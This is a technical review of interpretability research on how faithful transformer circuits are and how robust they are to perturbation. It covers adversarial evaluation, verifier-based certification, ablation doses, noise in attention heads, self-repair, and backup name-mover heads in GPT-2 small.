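uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit departs furthest from its model. For each of three tasks they took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, ran the circuit on all million pairs and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Largest |
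|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, a divergence of 5 means the circuit typically gives the model's favoured words about 1/150 of the probability the model does.

The ten worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it. The greater-than circuit held up best. Its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs. These typically combined a late start year such as 94, which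 left few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt that allowed almost any answer.

The high averages in the table are partly due to the test's design. Earlier work paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one that differed only in the names, but here a sentence about a drink at the store could be paired with a corrupted sentence about a kiss somewhere else. In such pairs, the rest of the model carried information about the wrong object and place. KL divergence also covers every possible next word, while Wang and colleagues' claim concerns only the choice between two names. The test is therefore stricter than the claim requires. Its most useful result is the gap between the average and the worst case, which a single faithfulness score would not show.

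Sampling can put limits on rare failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. But no number of samples gives such a bound on the worst case.

### Certifying a whole range of values

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They use neural network verifiers, programs that either prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output or report that they can't. A circuit C of a network G is patching-robust if, for every reference input x,

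‖ f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x) ‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z)

Here f_G(x) is the network's output and f_C(x | rest = α) is the circuit's output when the components outside it take the values α. Z is a continuous region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. H(Z) contains every combination of values that the outside components can take on inputs from Z. The two outputs may differ by at most the tolerance δ. A related guarantee, input robustness, fixes α and lets the input vary instead.

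To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues attach a copy of the circuit to the full network. The full network processes an input z from the region and passes the activations of its non-circuit parts to the copy, which processes x. The verifier must then prove that no z in the region moves the copy's output more than δ from the network's normal output on x. The proof covers only disturbances outside the circuit, so a certified circuit could still fail if one of its own components changes.

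Hadad and colleagues use this check in a search that removes components one at a time as long as the guarantee still holds. This search may not find the smallest circuit. In one of their examples, the network's output is the XOR of six nodes and always equals the input x₂. One node computes x₂, and two others each compute x₁. These three nodes form a valid circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel, and removing any one of the three breaks it. But removing both copies together leaves one node that still gives the right answer. A positive and a negative name mover head could partly cancel in a similar way, so testing heads one at a time can make both look indispensable.

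The experiments use image models that are standard in verification research. On those models, the sampling-based circuits lost their faithfulness under even tiny perturbations. The experiments did not certify a circuit in any language model. A single pass of the search needs one proof per component, or 32,491 proofs for the edges of GPT-2 small. Repeating the passes until no single edge can be removed could take about a billion proofs. A binary search would need only about 15, but it guarantees only that at least one edge in the circuit is necessary.

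Each proof would also be harder to obtain, because attention multiplies queries by keys and applies a softmax, and neither operation is piecewise linear. Verifiers can in principle give exact answers for piecewise-linear networks, but for attention they have to use approximate bounds on the output. If those bounds are too loose, a verifier can't certify a circuit even when the circuit is robust.

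## Choosing how to perturb the heads, and how strongly

Most faithfulness tests damage the part of the model outside the circuit. A test of whether the circuit survives damage has to perturb the circuit's own heads, and its result depends on the kind and strength of the perturbation. Setting head 9.9 of GPT-2 small to zero, halving its output and adding noise to it are different experiments, and the model could tolerate one but not another.

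### What each perturbation tests

| Perturbation | Question it answers | Where it leaves the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: replace the head's output with zero or an average | Does the model need what this head contributes? | Zero may be far from anything the head normally outputs. An average is usually closer, although perhaps no real prompt produces it. |
| Scaling: multiply the output by a number g | How strong does the head's signal have to be? | Near the normal range if g is close to 1, and outside it if g is large or negative. |
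| Swapping: insert the head's output from another prompt | Does the head carry the information that differs between the prompts? | The output is normal for this head, but it may contradict what the other heads report. |
| Random noise: add a random vector to the output | How precise does the head's output have to be? | Near the normal range if the noise is weak. Strong noise usually points in a direction that no prompt produces. |

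The last column matters because a model is trained only on activations that real text produces. If GPT-2 small fails after someone multiplies a head's output by −10, the circuit may still be robust to any disturbances that occur in practice. Swapping is the least likely to produce unrealistic activations, though it can still cause what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Scaling keeps the direction of a head's output, so everything the head writes gets weaker or stronger in the same proportion. Noise changes the direction, and models seem to be more sensitive to direction than to size. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that scrambling one large component of the residual stream by rotating it disrupted the model's predictions far more than shrinking it did. It also cites an experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja, who varied the direction of the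 hidden state while holding its size fixed and reached a similar conclusion. A circuit that still works when its heads run at half strength could therefore fail under noise that leaves their outputs at full size.

### Putting perturbations on one scale

Removal and swapping look like all-or-nothing operations, but both move a component's activation some distance from its normal value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure that distance against the gap between two contrasting prompts. Let a(x) be a unit's activation on the clean prompt and a(x′) its activation on the partner prompt, which has the opposite answer. The midpoint and the contrast are

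m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and the activation at dose λ is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the unit has its clean activation. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's activation, which is a full swap. Lower values push it beyond the partner. The scale therefore runs downwards, with more damage at lower values of λ. Turned round, the formula gives the dose for any replacement value v:

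λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

If a unit's activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the partner, then m is 2 and Δ is −4. Setting the unit to zero gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1, so zero ablation is a full swap for this pair. If the unit's mean over a dataset is 1, mean ablation gives λ = 2(2 − 1)/(−4) = −0.5. The table compares this pair with one where the partner's activation is 3.

| Perturbation | New activation | λ if the partner's activation is 0 | λ if the partner's activation is 3 |
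|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| Swap | 0 or 3 | −1 | −1 |

Only the swap gives the same dose in both cases. With the other methods, the dose depends on the pair of prompts and becomes very large when the two activations are close together. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the dose from mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value, even though it averages close to zero over a balanced set of pairs.

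With resampling, if half the prompts in the pool share the clean prompt's answer, a random replacement leaves the unit near λ = 1 about half the time and near λ = −1 the other half. The average dose is then zero, even though hardly any single run has a dose of zero. Averaging over these runs gives the same result as setting the dose to zero only if the model's response is linear between the two extremes. Ahmad and colleagues found an approximately linear response over this range for most of the units they studied.

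They regard that interval as the range of natural activations. This is a cautious choice, because the interval covers only the range between two particular prompts. In the right-hand column of the table, mean ablation has a dose of −5, even though it sets the unit to its average activation, 1, which must be fairly ordinary for it. A dose outside the interval therefore means only that the activation is unusual for that pair of prompts. A researcher would have to look at many more prompts to know whether it is unusual for the model.

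The main experiments used single neurons and similar units that output a single number, in four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements were true or false. A whole attention head outputs a vector, so perturbing it can also move its activation off the line between its values on the two prompts. Suppose a head outputs (4, 3) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the partner. Zero ablation changes the first number to its partner value, but it also deletes the 3 that both prompts share, which later components may rely on as a constant. To vary only the part that differs between the prompts, a researcher would have to replace the head's output with a point on the line, such as (2, 3) for λ = 0.

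Adding noise to a unit changes its signal by a different amount on each draw. Noise with standard deviation s spreads λ around 1 with a standard deviation of 2s/|Δ|, which is 0.5 for activations of 4 and 0 and s = 1. Half of the draws make the unit's signal stronger than normal. If the rest of the model responded linearly, the gains and losses would cancel and the average logit difference would not change, however many individual answers were wrong. Studies that add noise to a head should therefore report how often the model fails as well as the average logit difference.

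### Illustration 1: noise in attention scores

Noise in a head's queries or keys changes its attention scores, and so changes where it reads. Take a name mover head choosing between "Mary" and the first "John", and ignore every other position. If the score for "Mary" is higher by some gap, the softmax gives "Mary" a weight of

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

| Gap | Weight on "Mary" |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 |
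| 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 |

A head that starts with a gap of 4 can lose half of it and still read mostly from "Mary". If it loses the same amount again, the weight on "Mary" drops to 0.50, and any further loss makes it read mostly from "John". The weight therefore falls slowly at first and then steeply. Noise also lowers the weight more than it raises it. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower a gap of 4 by 2, the weight is either 0.998 or 0.88, and the average falls to 0.94 even though the noise averages zero. A real head chooses among many more positions, so there are more chances for noise to put another position ahead.

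Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) worked out the general case in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small disturbance to its queries or keys has almost no effect on its output, while a disturbance to the value it reads reaches the output almost unchanged. If a disturbance to the queries or keys is large enough to give another position the highest score, the head abruptly switches to that position. They call this "circuit collapse", although the term describes one head changing its target, and a circuit with several such heads might still give the right answer. Multiplying the query by a positive number can't cause it, because that scales every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. For example, halving the query of a head with a gap of 4 would reduce the gap to 2, so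 the head would still attend most to "Mary", but less sharply.

Menary and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to do addition, adding random noise to the lengths of the query, key and value vectors. About 1% of sharply focused attention patterns switched target when the noise reached 11% in one version of the model, and 7.5% and 5.5% in two others. Noise of 1% in all layers at once reduced accuracy by about 10%. When they added noise only to queries and keys, heads with spread-out attention accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Heads that put at least 95% of their attention on one position were stable at this noise level.

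That fits the theory, but Menary and colleagues point out that spread-out heads may simply be more common or more important in these models. Nobody knows whether the percentages hold for language models. The name movers in GPT-2 small give the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention, so they are not in the sharply focused group, and even mild noise in their scores should affect their output somewhat.

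### Illustration 2: noise in head outputs

Noise in a head's output goes into the residual stream. Suppose it enters just before the final normalisation, is half as large as the stream and is at right angles both to the stream and to the direction that separates "Mary" from "John". It adds nothing directly to the difference between the two names. But it makes the stream longer by a factor of

√(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118

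and normalisation divides by that length, so every logit shrinks to 1/1.118, or about 0.89, of its normal value (ignoring constant terms). GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of 3.56 would fall to 3.18. "Mary" would go from about 35 times as probable as "John" to about 24 times as probable, and the model would still rank "Mary" higher. Even noise twice as large as the stream would leave a difference of about 1.6.

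Random noise comes close to meeting these conditions. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the vector's length. Gaussian noise added at the end of the model therefore mostly weakens the model's preference for "Mary". The same amount of noise aimed along the direction that separates the two names could reverse that preference.

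Noise that enters earlier can do more harm, because later heads read it. Each of these heads normalises the stream before reading it, so even a head that is insensitive to the direction of the noise receives everything else at a smaller scale. Menary and colleagues perturbed the lengths of vectors for this reason. They argue that normalisation links information that would otherwise be independent.

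Researchers also need to state what the size of the noise is measured against. A single head's output is usually much smaller than the residual stream it is added to, so noise half the size of the head's output is much weaker than noise half the size of the stream. The noise in two experiments could differ by a large factor even if both are described as using "50% noise".

### Illustration 3: noise across several heads

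GPT-2 small has three name movers. Suppose each adds 1 to the logit difference, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Together the heads add a signal of 3. If the noise is independent in each head, some of it cancels, and the total noise has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 3/√3, or about 1.73, compared with 1 for a single head. If all three heads receive the same noise, the total noise has a standard deviation of 3, so the ratio stays at 1 and the extra heads don't help.

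With normally distributed noise, the total comes out negative, favouring the wrong name, in about 4% of cases when the noise is independent and 16% when it is shared. In between, n heads whose noise has correlation ρ improve the ratio by a factor of

√( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

which is 1.22 for three heads with a correlation of 0.5.

Whether noise is independent or shared depends partly on where it enters. Noise added to one name mover's output mostly stays in that head's contribution, but noise added to an S-inhibition head reaches the queries of all three name movers and can shift their attention in the same direction. Having several name movers should therefore protect the circuit against independent faults in those heads, but much less against a fault in the S-inhibition heads.

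### Noise in what the heads read

The closest thing to a dose experiment on heads is in Richard Wang's *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026). (He is not one of the researchers who found the indirect-object circuit.) He trained transformers with 10 million to 350 million parameters, then, without further training, corrupted the value vectors their heads read. The noise therefore entered before each head took its weighted average, not in the head's output.

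For every head and every text, Wang found the shortest value vectors, either the bottom quarter or the bottom half, and replaced each one with

v + ε m u

where m is the median length of the head's value vectors in that text, u is a vector of length 1 and ε is the dose. He tried five sources for u, one of which exists only in models with a particular kind of learned filter. For the other four, the table gives the increase in prediction error of an ordinary 124-million-parameter model when he corrupted the bottom half. An increase of 0.48 means that the model gives the correct next token about 62% of its normal probability, on a geometric average.

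| Source of the noise | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value vector from elsewhere, usually another text | 0.035 | 0.479 | 4.163 | 5.417 |
| A value vector from the same text | 0.033 | 0.482 | 4.170 | 5.337 |
| One random direction per head, used at every position | 0.024 | 0.102 | 0.544 | 3.240 |
| Fresh Gaussian noise at each position | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.692 |

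At ε = 0.4, a misplaced but real value vector did 15 times as much damage as Gaussian noise of the same length, and at ε = 0.8 it did 30 times as much. This may be partly because a head averages over many positions, as in the third illustration, so noise drawn separately at each position partly cancels. Noise in a fixed random direction doesn't cancel this way, but misplaced value vectors did more harm than even that, probably because they resemble information that later components can use.

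The pattern held in six Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the gap was smaller. In these models, Wang corrupted the bottom quarter, and misplaced vectors did one and a half to three times as much damage as Gaussian noise at doses up to 0.8. At 1.6, both were so destructive that the difference mostly disappeared. Gaussian noise is therefore the milder test, and a circuit that withstands it could still fail under a disturbance of the same size that resembles real information.

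Larger models weren't consistently more robust. When Wang corrupted the bottom quarter with misplaced vectors at a dose of 0.4, error rose by 0.110 in the 124-million-parameter model and 0.119 in the 350-million-parameter one. At 0.8, error rose by only 0.86 in the larger model, compared with 2.63 in the smaller one, but at 1.6 the larger model did worse.

Changing the attention mechanism made more difference. An ordinary softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention even if nothing in the text is relevant. Wang trained another set of models in which each head could assign some of its attention to an empty slot. At 124 million parameters, the share of attention that fell on corrupted vectors dropped from 36% to 20%, and the damage at a dose of 0.4 dropped from 0.110 to 0.021. These heads were more robust because they attended less to the noise, not because they could clean it up.

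A third set of models had a filter that weakened short value vectors. The filter reduced the damage to 0.042 at a dose of 0.4, but at 0.8 these models did worse than the ordinary model, with an increase of 4.40 compared with 2.63. The noise had made the corrupted vectors long enough to pass through the filter. An experiment at a single dose would have found the filter either helpful or harmful, depending on the dose.

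These results come from one trained copy of each model. They measure how well the models predict ordinary text when every head receives noise at once, so they are evidence about whether general behaviour survives. They don't show whether the heads of any particular circuit kept their roles.

### Noise at the input

An older method adds random noise to the input rather than to the heads. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with word replacement in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added Gaussian noise to its embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

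The circuit worked normally on the sentence with the changed word, but the noise damaged it. The name movers split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John", instead of putting the usual 0.58 on the correct name. Head 0.10 largely stopped attending from the second "John" to the first, because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully reverses the effect of replacing a word, but it recovered only 49% of the logit difference after noise. If the noise had only removed the information that "John" is repeated, restoring the heads that carry this information should have fully reversed its effect too. The paper suggests that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, and it recommends replacing words wherever a suitable replacement exists. It describes its evidence as tentative.

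*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of prompts that make a model change language, reports a similar problem. In six of ten test cases, Gaussian corruption made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of the expected ordinary English.

A broken baseline exaggerates how much a patch restores. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 3 in the patched run and 0 in the corrupted run, the patch recovers 75% of the effect. If noise pushes the corrupted run down to −4 and the patched run still reaches 3, the figure rises to 88%. The researchers repeated their main measurements with neutral words instead of noise and report that their conclusions about the mechanism's structure did not change.

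### Stable regions

How a model responds to a small perturbation also depends on how close its activations are to a boundary. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the residual stream at the last word after the first layer, giving vectors A and B, and then ran the first prompt with the stream set to

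A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For dissimilar prompts, the model's final activations barely moved at first, jumped sharply somewhere along the way and then barely moved again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For similar prompts, such as a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "a cloud of dust", the change was close to a straight line.

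Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is divided into stable regions. Small changes within a region have little effect on the output, but the output jumps when a change crosses into another region. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly. The jumps became sharper with more training and with larger size, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Changing the stream after the seventh layer of one model still produced a jump, though a smoother one.

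A circuit could therefore look completely robust at one dose and completely broken at a slightly higher one, so finding where it fails requires testing several doses in between. However, the experiment replaces the whole stream at one position, while perturbing one head changes only a small part of the stream. The sharp jumps don't contradict the straight-line response that Ahmad and colleagues measured, because they changed single units, usually much later in the model, and measured something different.

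The stable regions aren't equally wide in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed:

a(θ) = cos(θ) a + sin(θ) ‖a‖ d

Here a is the normal activation, ‖a‖ is its length, d is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and θ is the angle of rotation, which sets the strength of the perturbation. They applied the rotation after an early layer, usually at the last token, and measured how far it moved the residual stream near the end of the model. They took the angle at which this distance crossed a threshold as the edge of the stable region.

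Some of the directions carried a meaning. To get a gender direction, for instance, they averaged the difference between activations on sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, rotating towards the gender direction or a similar one for wealth moved the output more than rotating in random directions. The model also tolerated an even mixture of two meaningful directions slightly better than either one alone. They describe the edge of the region with the equation

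(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/x₂)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of rotation towards each direction, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts needed when using only one. If p is 2, the model responds to the total size of the disturbance and mixtures get no special tolerance. Random directions gave a value of about 2. Meaningful directions gave about 2.3 in six models from different families, which works out to an even mixture needing about 5% more rotation.

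The effect is small but consistent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret it as a sign of error correction. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. A model would therefore benefit from suppressing weak interference while letting real features through. The result agrees with Wang's comparison of real value vectors and Gaussian noise, in which disturbances that looked like information also did more harm than random ones of the same size.

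The effect of a perturbation also depends on its layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked a vector injected into the stream and found that later layers gradually removed it. The stream's direction returned towards normal, and the part of the disturbance along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The decay is the better evidence for active removal, because the direction would also recover if later layers added enough normal output to outweigh the disturbance. Noise in head 0.1 passes through many more layers than noise of the same size in head 9.9. Those layers can weaken the noise but can also act on it, so its effective strength differs between the two heads.

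### The missing experiment on a known circuit

No published study seems to have added random noise at a range of strengths to the heads of a known language-model circuit and recorded how the behaviour and the heads' roles change. The closest studies each lack at least one part of this design. Wang varied the strength of the corruption but applied it to every head at once. Zhang and Nanda examined a known circuit but added noise to the input, at only one strength. IBCircuit adds noise to heads, but only to find a circuit. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applies noise at a range of strengths to the attention and MLP outputs in every layer, without studying a particular circuit.

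The indirect-object circuit would suit this experiment because the normal roles of its heads are well documented. A researcher could add noise to the three name movers, scaled to each head's own variation across prompts, and compare independent noise with the same noise in all three. The share of wrong answers would show whether the behaviour survives, while where the name movers attend and how much the backup heads contribute would show whether the roles survive at the same noise level.

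To distinguish damage to the circuit from general disruption, we would also need to add equally strong noise to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Repeating the test with outputs taken from other sentences instead of Gaussian noise would show how much the result depends on the noise being Gaussian. The arithmetic above suggests that shared noise should cause more errors than independent noise, and that noise in an S-inhibition head should behave more like shared noise. But we can't use it to predict how strong the noise would have to be for GPT-2 small to start choosing the wrong name.

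## Removing circuit heads and measuring what compensates

Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small reduces its preference for the right name by only about 5%, because the backup name movers take over. The measured effect of removing a head therefore depends on both how much the head contributed and how much the rest of the model makes up for its loss.

The behaviour mostly survives when circuit heads are removed, but researchers disagree about whether the remaining components keep their roles. Some think dormant heads take on a new role after the removal. Others think later components respond to the missing signal as they always would have, and that the original description of the circuit omitted this response.

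### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts called for facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this after the Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one. They note that the compensation is only partial on average.

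The late MLPs also helped compensate for the ablation. In the intact model, they lowered the logit of the top answer, cancelling part of what the attention layers had added. After the ablation, they lowered it less, and the model also added more support for the answer.

This model has such redundancy even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout would make the redundancy easy to explain, because it switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

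### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between an ablation's total effect and its direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduces that contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has offset 60% of the drop. If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

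"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, concentrating on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the lost effect, which is called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal between tokens, and on some tokens the correct logit even rose after the ablation. For certain heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how ablation would change the logit. An average self-repair of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model will recover 60% of the lost effect on any particular prompt.

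### Normalisation, erasure and copy suppression

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or MLP. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and everything left counts for more. For a head with nothing but the normalisation after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

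If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. So a 2% change in the size of the stream is enough to produce nearly all the self-repair in the earlier example. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the stream shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they set it to zero.

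A second mechanism is erasure. Some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of what earlier heads wrote, and they write less of it when a head's output is removed. Rushing and Nanda attribute this effect to a small set of neurons, but the set differs between prompts.

Copy suppression, the mechanism in head 10.7, works similarly. If the name movers write less "Mary", the head suppresses "Mary" less. Suppose it always cancels 30% of what the name movers write. With three name movers adding 1.0 each, it subtracts 0.9 and leaves 2.1. With only one, it subtracts 0.3 and leaves 0.7. Removing two name movers therefore lowers the total by 1.4 instead of 2.0, even though the head follows the same rule. But copy suppression can compensate only by subtracting less, so it can't by itself explain why another head starts to add more to the right answer.

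### Where the lost contribution goes

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues repeated the removal of the three name movers, setting their outputs to zero. The average margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They used a single sentence template, which may be why their intact margin is lower than Wang and colleagues' 3.56. The table shows the direct contributions to the margin before and after the removal. The row for everything else is the total minus the other rows.

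| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else, including MLPs | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

Rushing and Nanda's measure, applied to the margin, gives a self-repair of −0.284 + 2.519 = 2.235, or 89% of the name movers' direct effect. Judging these heads only by the damage from removing them would underestimate their direct contribution by a factor of about nine.

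The backups' contribution tripled, the result Gong and colleagues emphasise. But the other 133 heads recovered slightly more of the margin, so the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation. The combined contribution of those other heads shifted from against the right name to in favour of it. They include the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had also seen weaken when the name movers were absent.

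At least two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed what they write when the name movers were removed. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and name mover 10.0 is in the next layer, so both backups read the residual stream before any name mover writes to it. Their direct contributions can grow only through normalisation, although the model may depend on them more once the name movers are gone.

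Removing the two groups separately and then together shows how much each covers for the other.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But about half of the margin remains, and the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one in 71% of prompts.

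### Searching for backups by removing heads twice

A backup that does little in the intact model is easily mistaken for a head with no role in the task. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, therefore ablates every candidate head twice: once in the intact model, and once with the name movers already removed. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

score = size of effect without the name movers − size of effect in the intact model

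The size of an effect is a weighted variance. If ablating the head changes the logit of token t by vₜ, then

size = Σₜ p(t) (vₜ − v̄)²

where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards any shift that affects all logits equally, since that would leave the predictions unchanged. The method averages the result over prompts.

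For example, if the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, "John" 0.2 and every other word zero, the size is 0.16 times the square of the change in the margin. If ablating a head lowers the margin by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.5 without the name movers, the sizes are 0.0016 and 0.0400, so the head's score is 0.0384. A head whose ablation lowers the margin by 0.1 in both cases scores zero, even if it is useful.

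The calculation can be done without knowing the right answer, so it is easy to apply to other tasks. But squaring discards the direction of the effect. A head that becomes more harmful after the removal gets a positive score, while a negative name mover that becomes less harmful gets a negative score, even though its change helps restore the margin. The method is designed to find components that grow in importance, so it tends to miss compensation from heads that become less harmful.

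On GPT-2 small, the scores separated the eight documented backups from the other 133 candidates with an area under the curve of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups. The best gradient-based method that used only the intact model reached an area of 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, reached 0.758.

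Other measurements of the intact model do identify the backups, however. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the recipient's name scored 0.96. Head 10.6 already gives "Mary" 0.29 of its attention in the intact model, but it adds only 0.07 to the margin, compared with 0.21 after the removal. At least part of what makes it a name mover is therefore present before the removal.

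### Tests of the recovered heads

A large disturbance might make many heads look more important, whichever heads the researcher removed. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the output and depth in the model. Removing these sets recovered the backups with an average area of only 0.40, slightly worse than chance, while removing just one real name mover gave 0.94. The backups are therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

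The freezing test checks whether this response matters to the answer. After removing the name movers, the researchers held a group of other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not compensate. The extra loss of margin measures how much the model depended on that compensation.

| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further loss of margin | Documented backups among them |
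|---|---|---|
| The eight documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after removal alone | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top eight by similarity to the name movers' activity | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the best gradient-based method | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

Freezing the backups lowers the margin from 2.29 to about 1.72, so their response causally supports the answer. But freezing a group with no documented backups lowers it by more than twice as much. A large drop therefore shows that a group's response matters, but not that the group is the backup branch. The list of eight may also be incomplete, because Gong and colleagues found two more candidates, 11.1 and 11.6, in a separate analysis that selected weak name-copying heads without removing anything.

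They also asked whether adding the recovered heads makes the circuit a better predictor of the damaged model, which bears on the survival of the explanation. For a circuit C, let r(C) be the fall in its average margin when it loses the name movers. Incompleteness is then

D(C) = | r(full model) − r(C) |

A circuit without backups scored 0.47, because it loses much more than the full model does. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced the score to 0.24, while adding random heads resulted in a score of 0.50. The documented circuit scored 0.30.

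The improvement is real, but this test is narrower than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which covers every possible set of removed heads. It also doesn't identify the heads that compensate. The group with the largest effects after removal reduced incompleteness the most, to 0.18, although it contains only one documented backup head and freezing it barely lowers performance.

In a final comparison, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each group of eight heads, and measured how far the margin on each prompt was from its value with the name movers and the documented backups removed. The average difference was 0.99 for the conditional co-ablation group and 1.24 for random heads. They describe 0.99 as a close match, which seems generous given that removing all eleven documented heads changes the average margin by 1.30. The co-ablation group did, however, reproduce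 the full set of predictions much better than random heads did.

### Weaker results beyond this circuit

Researchers have documented a list of backup heads only for the indirect-object circuit. For other cases, Gong and colleagues applied the freezing test to one head at a time to measure how much each head contributes to the repair, then checked whether their score ranked the heads in the same order. They tested four groups of removed heads (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three kinds of prompt.

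The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20. It was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The score therefore finds the documented backups well but poorly predicts how much a given head contributes to the repair, even after the name movers are removed.

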